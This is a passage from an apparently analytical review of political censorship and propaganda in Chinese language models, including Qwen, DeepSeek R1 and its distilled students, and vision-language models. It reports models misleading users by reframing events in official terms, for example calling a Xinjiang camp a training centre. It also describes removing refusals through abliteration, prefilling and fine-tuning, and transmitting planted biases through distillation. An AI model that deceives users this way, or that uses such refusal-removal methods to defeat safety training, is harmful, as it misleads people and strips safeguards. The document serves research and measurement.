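| Taiwan, English | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.93 |
| 1989, Traditional | +0.09 | +0.52 | +0.90 |
| 1989, Simplified | −0.01 | +0.42 | +0.86 |
| 1989, English | +0.06 | +0.67 | +0.82 |

The edit shifted Qwen's stance, most of all on 1989. Before the edit, the model was about as likely to agree that the army had fired on civilians as that it hadn't (0.57 and 0.58 in Traditional characters). Afterwards, it clearly favoured the true statement in all three scripts.

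But much of the official position survived. The edited Qwen still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters (down from 0.92), 0.98 in Simplified (from 1.00) and 0.80 in English (from 0.90). The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close variant, appeared in 166 of the original model's 243 open answers and in 115 of the edited model's. In Simplified characters, the edited model agreed that the 1989 protests were a "counter-revolutionary riot" with a probability of 0.60, and that they were a peaceful pro-democracy movement with a probability of 0.67. It also still used official names for the events as if they were its own.

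As with Bolt, the name used for the island affected the result. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the edited Qwen's probability of agreeing that the island belongs to the People's Republic fell to 0.33 in Traditional characters and 0.09 in English, but was still 0.80 in Simplified characters.

Abliteration barely changed Bolt's scores. Even after the edit, the gap between scripts in its scores on Taiwan was about half a point on the two-point scale. Bolt had refused only one of 243 questions before the edit, so hardly any of that gap came from refusals that abliteration could remove.

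Across the two models, the edit changed answers most on the topics that had drawn the most refusals. Scores rose by 0.43 to 0.61 on 1989, which Qwen had mostly refused to discuss, and by 0.21 to 0.35 on Taiwan, which it had mostly answered in official terms. Ko suggests that Alibaba trained Qwen's refusals and some of its scripted openings together, so that removing one weakened the other. The evidence linking refusals to larger changes is limited because only three pairs of statements concern 1989. The edited Qwen also stores 89 of its changed blocks at higher precision than the original does, which may have affected its answers. Bolt's editors only partly removed the refusal direction from some of its weights.

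### When agreement looks like a change of mind

An early pilot test by Ko had seemed to show a more dramatic effect. When Ko asked in Traditional characters whether Taiwan was part of the People's Republic, abliteration changed Bolt's answer from no to yes. Ko hypothesized that refusal training had been hiding a pro-Beijing stance and that the edit exposed it.

The full study did not support this. The edit made Bolt more likely to agree with statements in general. Its average probability of saying yes rose by about 0.1 for statements of the Taiwanese position and by about 0.04 for statements of Beijing's. In Traditional characters, the probability that it called Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, but the probability that it said Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic also rose, from 0.42 to 0.60 on one wording of the question. The pilot happened to use a question on which Bolt was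 nearly undecided, so a small increase in its probability of saying yes reversed the answer.

Refusal training may partly teach a model to say no, which would explain why removing refusals makes it more agreeable. Anyone who tests an edited model with single yes-or-no questions could therefore mistake this agreeableness for a change of stance. Ko's method of subtracting the two probabilities mostly avoids this problem.

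### Changing the stance itself

Ko's system prompt succeeded where abliteration had failed, raising the model's scores on both Taiwan and the 1989 protests. The prompt stated that Taiwan was a sovereign state and allowed the model to explain Beijing's claims but not to present them as fact. It did not mention the protests, so the model did more than copy the facts it was given.

Ko points out that this shows how readily the model follows instructions, not what it knows. A prompt with the opposite message would presumably work as well, but Ko did not try one. Ko also tested the prompt only on the edited Qwen, so it is unclear whether the original would have followed it. The experiment does show that claims that survive an edit to the model's weights can still change in response to a few sentences of text. Abliteration is the more drastic intervention, but it acts on refusal, while the prompt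 directly addressed the claims.

Changing the stance through the activations was harder. In the edited Bolt, Ko found a direction that distinguished prompts about Taiwan in Traditional characters from the same prompts in Simplified ones. Adding it to the model's activations moved the scores by at most 0.03 before the model began to break down. Adding a second direction, taken from the difference between pro-Taiwan and pro-Beijing answers, raised scores on eight new pairs of statements by 0.04 to 0.06. Reversing that direction lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11, and by about 0.2 at twice the strength. The reversal may have had more effect partly because the scores were already high.

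Ko did not try this on Qwen, and other methods may do better. Jiralerspong and Bricken moved Qwen3-8B between propaganda and a more truthful answer by changing the strength of one feature. An edit can therefore sometimes change a stance, but it has to target that stance.

Even refusal is a matter of degree. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank changed the strength of an intervention on Qwen3-8B's political direction in small steps, and refusals of Tiananmen prompts fell gradually. Intervening in the opposite direction made the model refuse prompts on other political topics, and the strength required varied by topic. The model could evidently refuse those topics too, but its training had left most of them below the threshold for refusal.

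### Comparison with refusals of harmful requests

Political refusals fail in much the same way as refusals of harmful requests when a model is given the first words of an answer, fine-tuned or abliterated, so they are not unusually weak. Qi and colleagues used the first two methods to overcome refusals of harmful requests, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Abliteration was originally designed to remove refusals of that kind.

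Safety refusals and political refusals differ in what the model says once the refusal fails. A developer who trains a model not to explain how to build a weapon has no reason to teach it a detailed false method, so the model usually tries to give the real one. On political questions, Chinese developers have often taught an alternative answer, and pretraining on state media may also have supplied one. A model that no longer refuses may therefore still give that answer, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to whether someone has removed its political training, though it is a fair guide to whether someone has broken its safety training.

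Harm refusals are also much more uniform across developers. Rager and colleagues ran their search on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, on the DeepSeek and Perplexity models built from it, and on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. All refused to help with subjects such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, but only the DeepSeek model and the compressed Perplexity model refused a broad range of topics sensitive to the Communist Party. Several companies train models to decline the same harmful requests, whereas Perplexity was trying to undo DeepSeek's political training, so this difference does not mean that harm refusals are inherently more durable.

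Political refusals and harm refusals seem to share part of their mechanism. Abliteration finds the direction it removes using only harmful and harmless requests, yet it removed every refusal on 1989 from Ko's Qwen and nearly all political refusals from the two Qwen3 models that Casademunt and colleagues tested. But when Frank removed the harm direction from Qwen3-8B, many political refusals remained. The edit to Ko's Qwen changed weights in all 48 layers, and the Qwen3 models had also received some retraining. These differences may explain the stronger effect. It's also possible that the model detects political and harmful requests separately and then uses a common process to refuse them.

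Abliteration removes political and safety refusals together, by design, so it doesn't suit anyone who wants a model that will discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown but still decline to help with a weapon. Retraining can be more selective. The compressed version of R1-1776 still refused most harmful subjects, but it had also gone back to refusing questions about Tiananmen.

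## Inheritance by models trained on another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher answers a large set of questions and the student learns to reproduce the answers. A developer with fuller access to the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. In both cases the student gains some of the teacher's ability at much lower cost, without anyone copying the teacher's weights.

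A student model could pick up a political disposition directly if its training data includes the teacher's answers about Tiananmen or Taiwan. It might also pick up the disposition from traces in the teacher's answers about mathematics or cooking. Or the student may have started as a Chinese model with its own political slant, in which case the teacher may have added nothing.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

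Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from R1 using about 800,000 samples. Four started as Qwen models from Alibaba and two as Llama models from Meta. *R1dacted* tested all six on its 10,030 English prompts, chosen because R1 suppressed them. Each distilled model refused or gave formulaic answers to between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts, or about 15 to 30. Most of the prompts that drew these responses concerned Tiananmen.

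Other researchers found much more of R1's behaviour in the same family of models. Rager and colleagues searched the 70-billion-parameter version for forbidden topics and found that it refused to discuss subjects including Taiwan, human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and censorship itself. Llama-3.3-70B, the model DeepSeek started from, did not refuse to discuss them, so the refusals must come from DeepSeek's training. In Cyberey and Evans's tests, smaller versions often refused or gave official answers, and one smaller version mostly gave propaganda in Frank's Chinese-language test.

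Casademunt and colleagues considered studying the 70-billion-parameter version but left it out because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1. They suggest this may be because it was built from Llama, which is uncensored. Their result is compatible with Rager and colleagues' findings, since a model can be less censored than R1 and still refuse many subjects. *R1dacted*'s near-zero rates are harder to reconcile with the other results, and they count against the statement in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* that R1's censorship "transfers to models distilled from it".

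Part of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. Rager and colleagues asked the model to write six requests about each term, and classed the term as forbidden if the model refused to write or answer at least half of them. Their search shows which subjects a model refuses, but not how often it refuses ordinary questions. A model that refused a few narrow terms in each of many areas would look heavily censored in their results and almost uncensored in *R1dacted*'s. *R1dacted* also counted only refusals and formulaic answers, so a student that reasoned at length and then gave a false account in its own words would have counted as uncensored. It also tested the students only in English, a language in which Frank's small DeepSeek model refused nothing.

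These differences probably don't explain everything. If the 70-billion-parameter model refused 0.15% of requests regardless of subject, it would refuse at least three out of six only about once in 15 million attempts. Its refusals must therefore be highly concentrated on certain subjects, or the two groups ran it differently. Cyberey and Evans also looked for political responses without reasoning, the same sign *R1dacted* used, and found them often, whereas *R1dacted* found refusals or formulaic answers without reasoning for at most seven of the 10,030 prompts in any of the six models.

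The prompt format could be responsible. In most of the few responses that *R1dacted* counted as censored, the model had first written something in its reasoning section. In the example the paper prints, the model greets the user there and introduces itself as DeepSeek-R1. A greeting normally belongs in an answer, so the researchers' software may have opened the reasoning section automatically and the model may have begun its answer there. Opening the reasoning section removed almost all of R1's own suppression, so it could easily have done the same to the models trained on R1's outputs. Running the six models with and without the opening would test this guess.

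The distilled models' wording is good evidence that some of R1's political answers were in the training data. When these models refuse, they use R1's sentence about being "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". *R1dacted* also calls it plausible that the data included some suppressed answers. The 70-billion-parameter model seems to have learned to skip its reasoning as part of the refusal, as R1 does. Rager and colleagues found that it skipped its reasoning in 96% of refusals, but when they forced it to do so on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

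The starting model's contribution is less clear. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar Communist Party feature in Qwen3-8B and in a DeepSeek model built on it, so a student can apparently keep political features it already had. But training a model to reason can weaken its existing behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary assistant models and found that a safety score based on how often a model resisted harmful prompts fell from 80% to 20%. A student's earlier political training might weaken in the same way.

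### Adding political answers to the training data

*R1dacted* reports that training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning samples with ten official answers about Taiwan among them was enough to make it suppress most new questions on the subject. With 30 official answers, it suppressed 191 of 200, or 95.5%. Suppression also rose, by less, on 200 questions from ten other political categories. On questions about biology, chemistry and physics, the model more often answered without reasoning, but those answers weren't necessarily wrong.

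Adding political answers to the training data hardly reduced the model's abilities. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems was 81.2%, compared with 84.6% after the same training without political answers, but its score on a set of difficult science questions was higher, at 43.4% compared with 41.9%. Adding a single political answer had lowered the mathematics score to 81.0%, so the drop does not grow with the amount of political data and may be due to chance. A developer who checked only benchmark scores would probably not notice that the model's political answers had changed.

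The model seems to have learned how to treat the subject more than a set of claims. Ten answers chosen to cover different aspects of Taiwan produced 84.5% suppression, compared with 82% for ten random ones. If the model had learned the official case claim by claim, broader coverage should have helped more. Qwen probably had earlier political training, which makes the spread to other categories harder to interpret.

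The 30 answers made up 2.9% of the training samples. The same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would be more than 23,000 political answers. DeepSeek trained R1 and its students largely on logic, reasoning and code, so the share of political answers was probably much lower. That could explain why the students behave less consistently than R1. However, the experiment varied the number and share of political answers together, so it can't show which matters more.

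Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained Llama, an American model, on mixtures of DeepSeek and Claude answers. Its answers shifted further as DeepSeek's share rose from 25% to 100%, so starting from an American model evidently does not protect a student that trains directly on a Chinese model's political answers.

This experiment is weaker evidence about general inheritance. The researchers describe testing the student on "the same sensitive queries" after each pass through the data, so it may have been repeating memorised answers. Their measure also does not separate evasion from official claims. The answers came from DeepSeek's service, so its filters may have produced some of them. A student trained on a filter's stock refusal could learn to produce it without any filter, and its weights would then contain a behaviour that the teacher's weights never had.

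A student model can also show a bias more often than its teacher. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) found a deliberately planted bias in 69.4% of a teacher's answers on one task and in 76.9% of its student's. How much a student inherits therefore depends heavily on the training data, so it is a poor measure of how deeply the teacher holds a disposition.

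### Traits carried in unrelated text

Removing every political answer from the training data might not stop a student model from inheriting its teacher's political values. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

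Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a direction in the model's activations. Let h be the activations for a prompt. They calculated two averages over many prompts:

v(teacher) = average of [h with the owl instruction − h with a neutral instruction]

v(student) = average of [h after training − h before training]

During training, the student's average shift came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift along its own direction removed more than half the preference.

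This explains why the effect usually needs a teacher and student built from the same model. Shifting a model's activations towards owls also changes which numbers it tends to write, in ways that depend on its weights. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, and so acquire the preference for owls. In a different model, a shift towards owls affects numbers differently. Blank and colleagues found that directions from OLMo, another open model, made number sequences from Qwen harder to predict.

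*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the idea that the signal depends on details of the weights unrelated to meaning. Adding random noise to the teacher's and student's weights made the effect 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering the data by meaning may therefore fail to control what a student inherits.

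The effect has limits that matter for political training. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all of a model's weights. A constant shift is also better suited to transmitting a general love of owls than a rule that applies only to questions about Tiananmen. If R1 handles a geometry problem just as an uncensored model would, its solution carries no political signal.

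A disposition learned from narrow examples can still affect ordinary answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 scenarios to train one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people in pursuit of its task, and another to avoid that risk. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers trained student models only on the correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59% of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31% after learning from the risk-accepting one. For Granite, an IBM model, the figures were 52% and 28%.

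The two teachers would have chosen different tokens at only about 2% of positions in the answers. Leaving those tokens out of training narrowed the gap by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. The effect persisted when another model rewrote the answers. It was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, and Granite showed almost no difference with those teachers. The teachers refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the experiment could not show whether a tendency to refuse passes to students in this way.

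Gisler and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the training text could stop a model from inheriting another model's preference. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. A copy trained on these paraphrases named dolphins as its favourite animal about 18 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. When the sentences were unrelated to dolphins, the difference was 19 points. The effect was much weaker for some other animals and was not significant for owls.

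*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) suggests a more cautious reading of such results. In its experiments, which included models that process images, the student mostly picked up the concept of an animal, and it made little difference whether the teacher loved or hated it. A student in Gisler and colleagues' test might therefore have become more likely to mention dolphins without liking them more. This matters for values because a student that inherited only the concept of Taiwan might mention the island more often without taking Beijing's side.

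Political attitudes may pass more readily through varied text than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that broad questions can make transfer possible even between different models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that favourable attitudes to Ronald Reagan, Stalin, the United Kingdom and Catholicism could pass between model families through general text from which the researchers had filtered references to the subject. However, liking a leader is a much simpler disposition than knowing which questions to refuse and how to answer the rest with the official account.

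Casademunt and colleagues came closer to testing the mandated disposition itself. In their experiments, retraining Qwen3 models on DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to general questions did not make them more truthful, although retraining on the original Alpaca answers had. The paper's main text reports that the DeepSeek answers lowered honesty scores, but an appendix describes the scores as close to those of models that had not been retrained. A fall might mean that DeepSeek's ordinary answers carried some of its political disposition. If the scores didn't change, the original answers probably had some benefit that DeepSeek's lacked. The Qwen3 models already had political training, so the experiment could not show whether ordinary answers can pass the disposition to a model without such training.

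### Western products built on Chinese models

A Western company can start from a Chinese model's weights or train its own model on a Chinese model's outputs, and the risks differ. Perplexity's R1-1776 started from R1's weights, and compression alone brought political refusals back in a related 70-billion-parameter model. A model trained only on outputs can inherit only what is in its training text, so its developer has a better chance of keeping out the disposition to refuse by checking the data.

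NVIDIA's Bolt was trained partly on data that Chinese models helped generate, and it leans towards Beijing in Simplified characters. Direct political examples or mainland web text in pretraining could explain this, which shows how hard it is to trace a political answer to its source after training. Subliminal learning is a less likely explanation if Bolt and the Chinese models started from different initial weights.

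A controlled test would start with an American base model that has had no political post-training. Researchers could train one copy on DeepSeek's answers to a broad set of questions and another on a Western model's answers to the same questions, then repeat both runs without the political questions. If the DeepSeek-trained copy favoured Beijing only when the political questions were included, a developer could protect a product like Bolt by removing them. If it still favoured Beijing without them, the developer would need a different teacher model.

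## The shift from refusing to answering in official terms

Companies retrain their models for each release, so state-mandated value training can produce different behavior from one version to the next. Two studies tracked this behavior across successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Both found that newer versions answer in official terms more often or more strongly, but their findings differ on whether refusals have become rarer.

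Frank put the same 16 Chinese questions on sensitive topics to Qwen models from three generations. Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024, refused one question (6%). Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four (25%), and two Qwen3.5 models refused none. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers that were not refusals for official framing on Frank's five-point scale. The average rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to the maximum of 5.

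Refusals were never the main form of control in this series, although Frank concludes that official answers have replaced them in that role. Qwen2.5 already answered almost everything, mostly with propaganda. Refusals then rose before they fell. The fall could be chance, since all four refusals would land on the same model about one time in ten even if Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were equally likely to refuse. Gemini also labelled two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short scripted statements, as similar to refusals.

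### Models that describe photographs

In August 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues published a much larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested nine open-weight models that accept images as well as text. Seven were Chinese, and the other two came from Meta and the French company Mistral. The test centered on 200 photographs on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the protests of 1989. Of these, 155 showed subjects with a record of censorship or suppression, and the other 45 were officially acceptable, such as the standard portrait of Mao.

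Each model described each photograph three times in Chinese and three times in English. These descriptions and some further tests produced 21,708 answers. Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, labelled every answer for refusal and, separately, for reframing. Three human experts labelled a sample of 200. The figures below are based on Opus's labels unless stated otherwise.

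An answer counted as reframing if it advanced the government's account against the documented record. For example, Qwen3.5-9B said a photograph of detainees in a fenced yard in Xinjiang showed a vocational training centre, and blamed foreign forces for the idea that it was a camp. About 75% of the reframed answers used a euphemism or replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one, 52% openly endorsed the official position, and many did both.

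The models reframed 16.0% of their answers in Chinese and 5.9% in English, but refused slightly less often in Chinese (3.4%) than in English (4.9%). Every model reframed more in Chinese, according to both judges. After adjusting for the task and the model's country of origin, Yang and colleagues estimated that a Chinese prompt multiplied the odds of reframing by 3.67.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose one model reframes 2% of its English answers and another reframes 30%. Their odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.020 and 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying both by 3.67 gives odds of 0.075 and 1.57, which are probabilities of about 7% and 61%. The same multiplier adds five percentage points to the first model's rate and 31 to the second's.

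The results roughly follow this pattern. Reframing rose from 1.6% to 6.4% in the two Western models and from 7.1% to 18.7% in the Chinese ones. The Chinese models' rise was larger in percentage points, but Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how much the odds changed. So the larger rise is not good evidence that training for the mandate made the Chinese models more sensitive to language. But with only two Western models, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

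The same arithmetic weakens one of the paper's arguments for government influence. Yang and colleagues point out that the gap between Chinese and Western models is much larger on sensitive photographs, which a general difference in training data or ability would not explain. Chinese models reframed 18.4% of their answers about sensitive photographs and Western models 5.9%, compared with 3.5% and 0.4% for less sensitive ones. The gap is larger on sensitive photographs in percentage points, but the Chinese models' odds of reframing an answer were about 3.6 times the Western models' on those photographs and about ten times on the rest. The second ratio is very uncertain, since the Western models reframed only two answers about the less sensitive photographs. Still, whether the gap is concentrated on sensitive subjects depends on the scale used to measure it.

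### Names and silhouettes

Whether the prompt named a subject or showed a photograph of it mattered even more than the language. When the researchers named a person or event in text, the models reframed 36.5% of their answers and refused 25.0%. When they showed a photograph of the same subject and asked for a description, the figures were 9.8% and 1.4%. The lower figures may simply reflect the models' failure to recognise many of the people and events in the photographs.

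To test whether reframing depends on visual detail, the researchers made seven versions of 14 images, including a grayscale copy, an outline of the edges and a bare silhouette. Reframing fell only from 3.4% with the original images to 2.4% with the silhouettes. Almost all the silhouette cases came from three images. Reframing appeared in nine of 54 answers about the 1989 hunger strike, five about mass Covid testing, and three about Chai Ling, a student leader in 1989. It did not appear in answers about silhouettes of ordinary subjects, such as a cat or a marathon crowd.

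Yang and colleagues infer that the models recognised the famous shapes. That may be right, but the judges knew what each image showed and the models weren't told. If a model mistook the outline of the hunger strikers for a celebration, a judge could have taken the error for a deliberate euphemism. The marathon crowd can't rule this out, because there is no official account of a marathon that a wrong guess could resemble. The same doubt applies to some full photographs. Qwen2-VL-7B described tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". The judges were instructed to ignore random errors, but it is hard to tell an error from a euphemism in a single answer.

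### Two series that disagree about refusals

Yang and colleagues' nine models included four generations of Qwen, each with 2,412 answers. The table sets them beside Frank's series.

| Generation | Refusals, Frank | Official framing, Frank (1 to 5) | Refusals, Yang and colleagues | Reframed answers, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | not tested | not tested | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6% | 4.33 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
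| Qwen3 | 25% | 4.83 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 5.00 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Official framing rises at every step in both series, but refusals move in opposite directions. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, refusals rose in Frank's test and fell in Yang and colleagues', and at the next step the reverse happened. Both results may be accurate, because the studies used different Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and very different tasks. But together they don't show a steady decline in refusals. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, newer than any model in the table, refused most of Ko's questions about 1989.

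In Yang and colleagues' data, refusals fell by 4.4 percentage points between the first and last generations, while reframing rose by 28.2. They describe this as a migration from refusal to reframing, but even if every lost refusal had become a reframed answer, that would explain less than a sixth of the increase. Most of the new reframing must have replaced answers that neither refused nor took the official line, such as a plain description of a crowd.

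Better image recognition could cause this shift without any change in political training. A more capable model identifies more of the people and events in the photographs, so it can give the official account of them more often. Comparing older and newer models only on subjects named in text would test this. The newer models also write about four times as much, which leaves more room for an official claim. But length can't be the whole explanation, because when asked what was happening in an image instead of being asked to describe it, the models gave shorter answers but reframed more often.

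Open endorsement also became more common, appearing in 47% of the first generation's reframed answers and 75% of the last generation's. In one example, Qwen3.5-9B accurately described a memorial march for Tibetans who had set themselves on fire, then called the march foreign-backed separatist propaganda.

### Why refusal counts mislead

Counting only refusals would rank Frank's models almost backwards. The two Qwen3.5 models refused none of the Chinese questions and answered in the most official terms. GLM-4 and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused three or four each, yet had the lowest scores for official framing, 1.08 and 1.83. A developer could therefore improve its model's result on a refusal count by replacing every refusal with propaganda.

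Automatic searches for typical wording have the same weakness. A keyword test in Yang and colleagues' study caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of reframed answers. Combining three tests based on wording and length still missed 83.5% of reframed answers. For this reason, *Refusal Steering* (2025), which adjusts how Qwen models respond to political questions, uses an AI judge instead of keyword matching. The paper lists official narratives, changes of subject and omissions among the ways Chinese models avoid a question without openly refusing.

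Refusal and reframing can also appear in the same answer, so a single label would leave one of them out. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, refused to describe a photograph of a protest banner on Beijing's Sitong Bridge in 2022. It said the banner was illegal political propaganda and that people should report such material to the authorities.

Counting refusals and reframed answers separately still misses omissions. Yang and colleagues looked for answers that described the visible scene correctly but left out the facts that gave it meaning. Chinese models did this for 55% of sensitive images and 44% of the others. Western models did so for about 41% of each group in Opus's ratings, although GPT-5.5's ratings showed a moderate difference there too. Most of these omissions are probably ordinary incompleteness, since describing a photograph doesn't require giving its history.

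When a model refuses to answer, users know that it is withholding something and can look elsewhere. A user who asks what a photograph shows and gets a fluent account of a training centre has no such warning.

### How far to trust the judges

Measuring reframing requires judgment, and AI judges classify answers differently from people. Frank compared several judges on 96 answers from models with edited activations. A human reviewer classed 16% as evasion in line with the party's position, Claude Haiku 32%, and Gemini 45%. The human agreed with Gemini on only 14 of the 43 answers it flagged, and classed about half of the other 29 as partly factual. Gemini apparently misclassified incomplete answers as political ones.

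Gemini also scored the Qwen series, and Frank did not check Qwen3.5's perfect scores against human ratings. They have some indirect support, because Gemini's scores put Qwen2.5, the small DeepSeek model, Phi-4-mini and GLM-4 in the same order as the share of propaganda that human reviewers found in their Chinese answers. Gemini's scores therefore seem to distinguish models that mostly repeat propaganda from models that mostly don't, but this gives little reason to trust the difference between 4.83 and 5.

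Yang and colleagues' model judges made the opposite error. By majority vote, the human experts identified 41 reframed answers in the sample of 200. Opus found only 18 of these and GPT-5.5 found 19, with very few false alarms. The studies asked different questions, which may explain the conflict. Frank's judges had to assign each answer to one of eight categories, several of which overlap. Yang and colleagues' model judges had to identify a particular strategy and quote the words that showed it. Their human experts could also consider whether official state media would need to edit the answer, which probably helped them identify more reframed answers.

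The human labels are a weak standard. Pairs of experts agreed 65% of the time on whether an answer was reframed. They labelled about 31% of answers as reframed, and two people who applied that label at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time.

Yang and colleagues argue that missed cases matter little for comparisons. If a judge finds 45% of the reframing in both groups, both rates fall by the same factor and their ratio barely changes. This argument fails when the judge misses a larger share in one group. Opus missed all six reframed answers from Western models in the human sample, but only 17 of 35 from Chinese models. It therefore exaggerated the contrast, finding that Chinese models reframed 3.2 times as often as Western ones, while GPT-5.5 and the human majority found that they did so only 1.6 times as often.

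A similar error could inflate the rise across Qwen generations if judges detect open endorsement more easily than euphemism. This error is unlikely to explain the whole rise, which was about sevenfold as judged by Opus and more than fivefold as judged by GPT-5.5.

Small samples are a further problem. Frank screened 46 models to measure how much more often they censored questions about China than matched questions about Western events. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, the difference was 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind, but nine points with 32. The difference fell from 75 to −3 for a DeepSeek model and rose from −50 to +74 for Baidu's Ernie. In the larger screen, only four of the 38 models with usable results had differences that exceeded 20 points. These were Ernie, Qwen3-8B, Amazon's Nova and a model from the Chinese company Meituan.

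Frank attributes the changes to noise, because each of the eight answers moves a rate by 12.5 points, but noise can't plausibly explain Kimi's change. A model that censors 9% of questions would censor seven out of eight less than once in a million attempts. The two screens must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how hard the questions were or which host ran the model. Frank's Qwen series used only 16 Chinese questions, so a different choice of questions could substantially change its refusal rates too.

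### Is reframing deeper than refusal?

Reframing uses more of a model's knowledge than refusing does. A model can refuse with one memorised sentence, but to reframe the Tibetan memorial, Qwen3.5 had to identify what the march was about and which official position applied. A model can also adapt its reframing to new wording. When Ko called the island "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the unedited Qwen3.8 described that republic as "so-called" or denied its existence in 17 of 36 open answers. Reframing also persists after refusals are removed, as Ko's abliterated Qwen still affirmed Beijing's claim to Taiwan.

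A model's use of knowledge is weaker evidence of deeply instilled values than it may seem. In the Tibetan example, the official account came after about 900 characters of accurate description. The model needed knowledge to select the right official passage, but it didn't need to connect that passage with the rest of its knowledge. The two Qwen3 models marked their own official claims as false, which suggests that such connections are often missing.

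Reframing also fails the language test more clearly than refusal does. In Yang and colleagues' study, switching from English to Chinese nearly tripled the rate of reframing but slightly lowered the rate of refusal. The reframed answers used much the same mix of euphemism, endorsement and deflection in both languages, so the models seem to have one way of reframing that Chinese prompts trigger more often. Reframing became much rarer when a photograph replaced a name, although that may be because the models were poor at recognizing the photographs.

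Reframing's survival after abliteration partly reflects the choice of tool, since Ko's short system prompt changed most of the claims that abliteration left intact. Researchers also understand how refusal works better than how reframing works. Frank traced refusal to a small set of attention heads, but apparently no one has done the same for reframing, which might depend on a much larger part of the network or on an equally small part that researchers haven't found.

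On balance, reframing is harder to detect and remove with existing tools than refusal. That makes it more durable in practice, but there is little evidence that it is closer to a value. The best sign of a value is that the two Qwen3.5 models answered Frank in official terms in both English and Chinese.

### Did the limit on refusals cause the change?

China's standard allows a model to refuse at most 5% of the questions it should answer, which gives companies a reason to replace refusals with acceptable answers, but the timing does not fit this explanation well. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, CSET's translation of the draft national standard, dates the technical document behind the standard to February 2024, and that document already contained the limit. Every Qwen model in both series came out after it, and Qwen3, which refused the most in Frank's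 test, appeared more than a year later.

Enforcement may have become stricter over time. The Standardization Administration of China issued the final standard in April 2025, the same month Qwen3 was released, and it took effect that November, around the time of Qwen3.5's release or a few months before. But the standard also calls for a bank of questions that models should refuse, and a company might well include many of Frank's hostile Chinese questions. The company would then have a reason to make Qwen3.5 refuse those questions more often.

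A training method in Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) offers a more specific mechanism for the shift from refusing to answering. The company's Qwen team used a guard model, which labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, to train Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. When the team rewarded safety alone, refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6% of test prompts. The team then tried a combined reward, in which an unsafe answer scored −10 or lower, a refusal scored −5 or lower, and any other answer kept its score for helpfulness. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and the model remained much safer than before training.

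If the guard model treated a factual account of 1989 as unsafe and the official account as safe, the factual answer would score at most −10 and a refusal at most −5. A fluent official answer with a helpfulness score of 2 would score higher than both, so training would favour reframing even if nobody had written an example of it.

It is unclear whether the guard model would label the accounts this way. Its written policy covers only demonstrably false political information that could deceive the public or cause social harm, but in practice it seems to flag more than that. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for Taiwanese text, examined 21 harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard had flagged in its strict mode. Eighteen were political, and many were general discussion of public figures. On Alibaba's own set of Chinese political prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 out of 100 for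 accuracy in finding harmful ones, while seven guard models from other developers scored between 6 and 48. Alibaba evidently treats many political prompts as harmful that other developers' guards let through.

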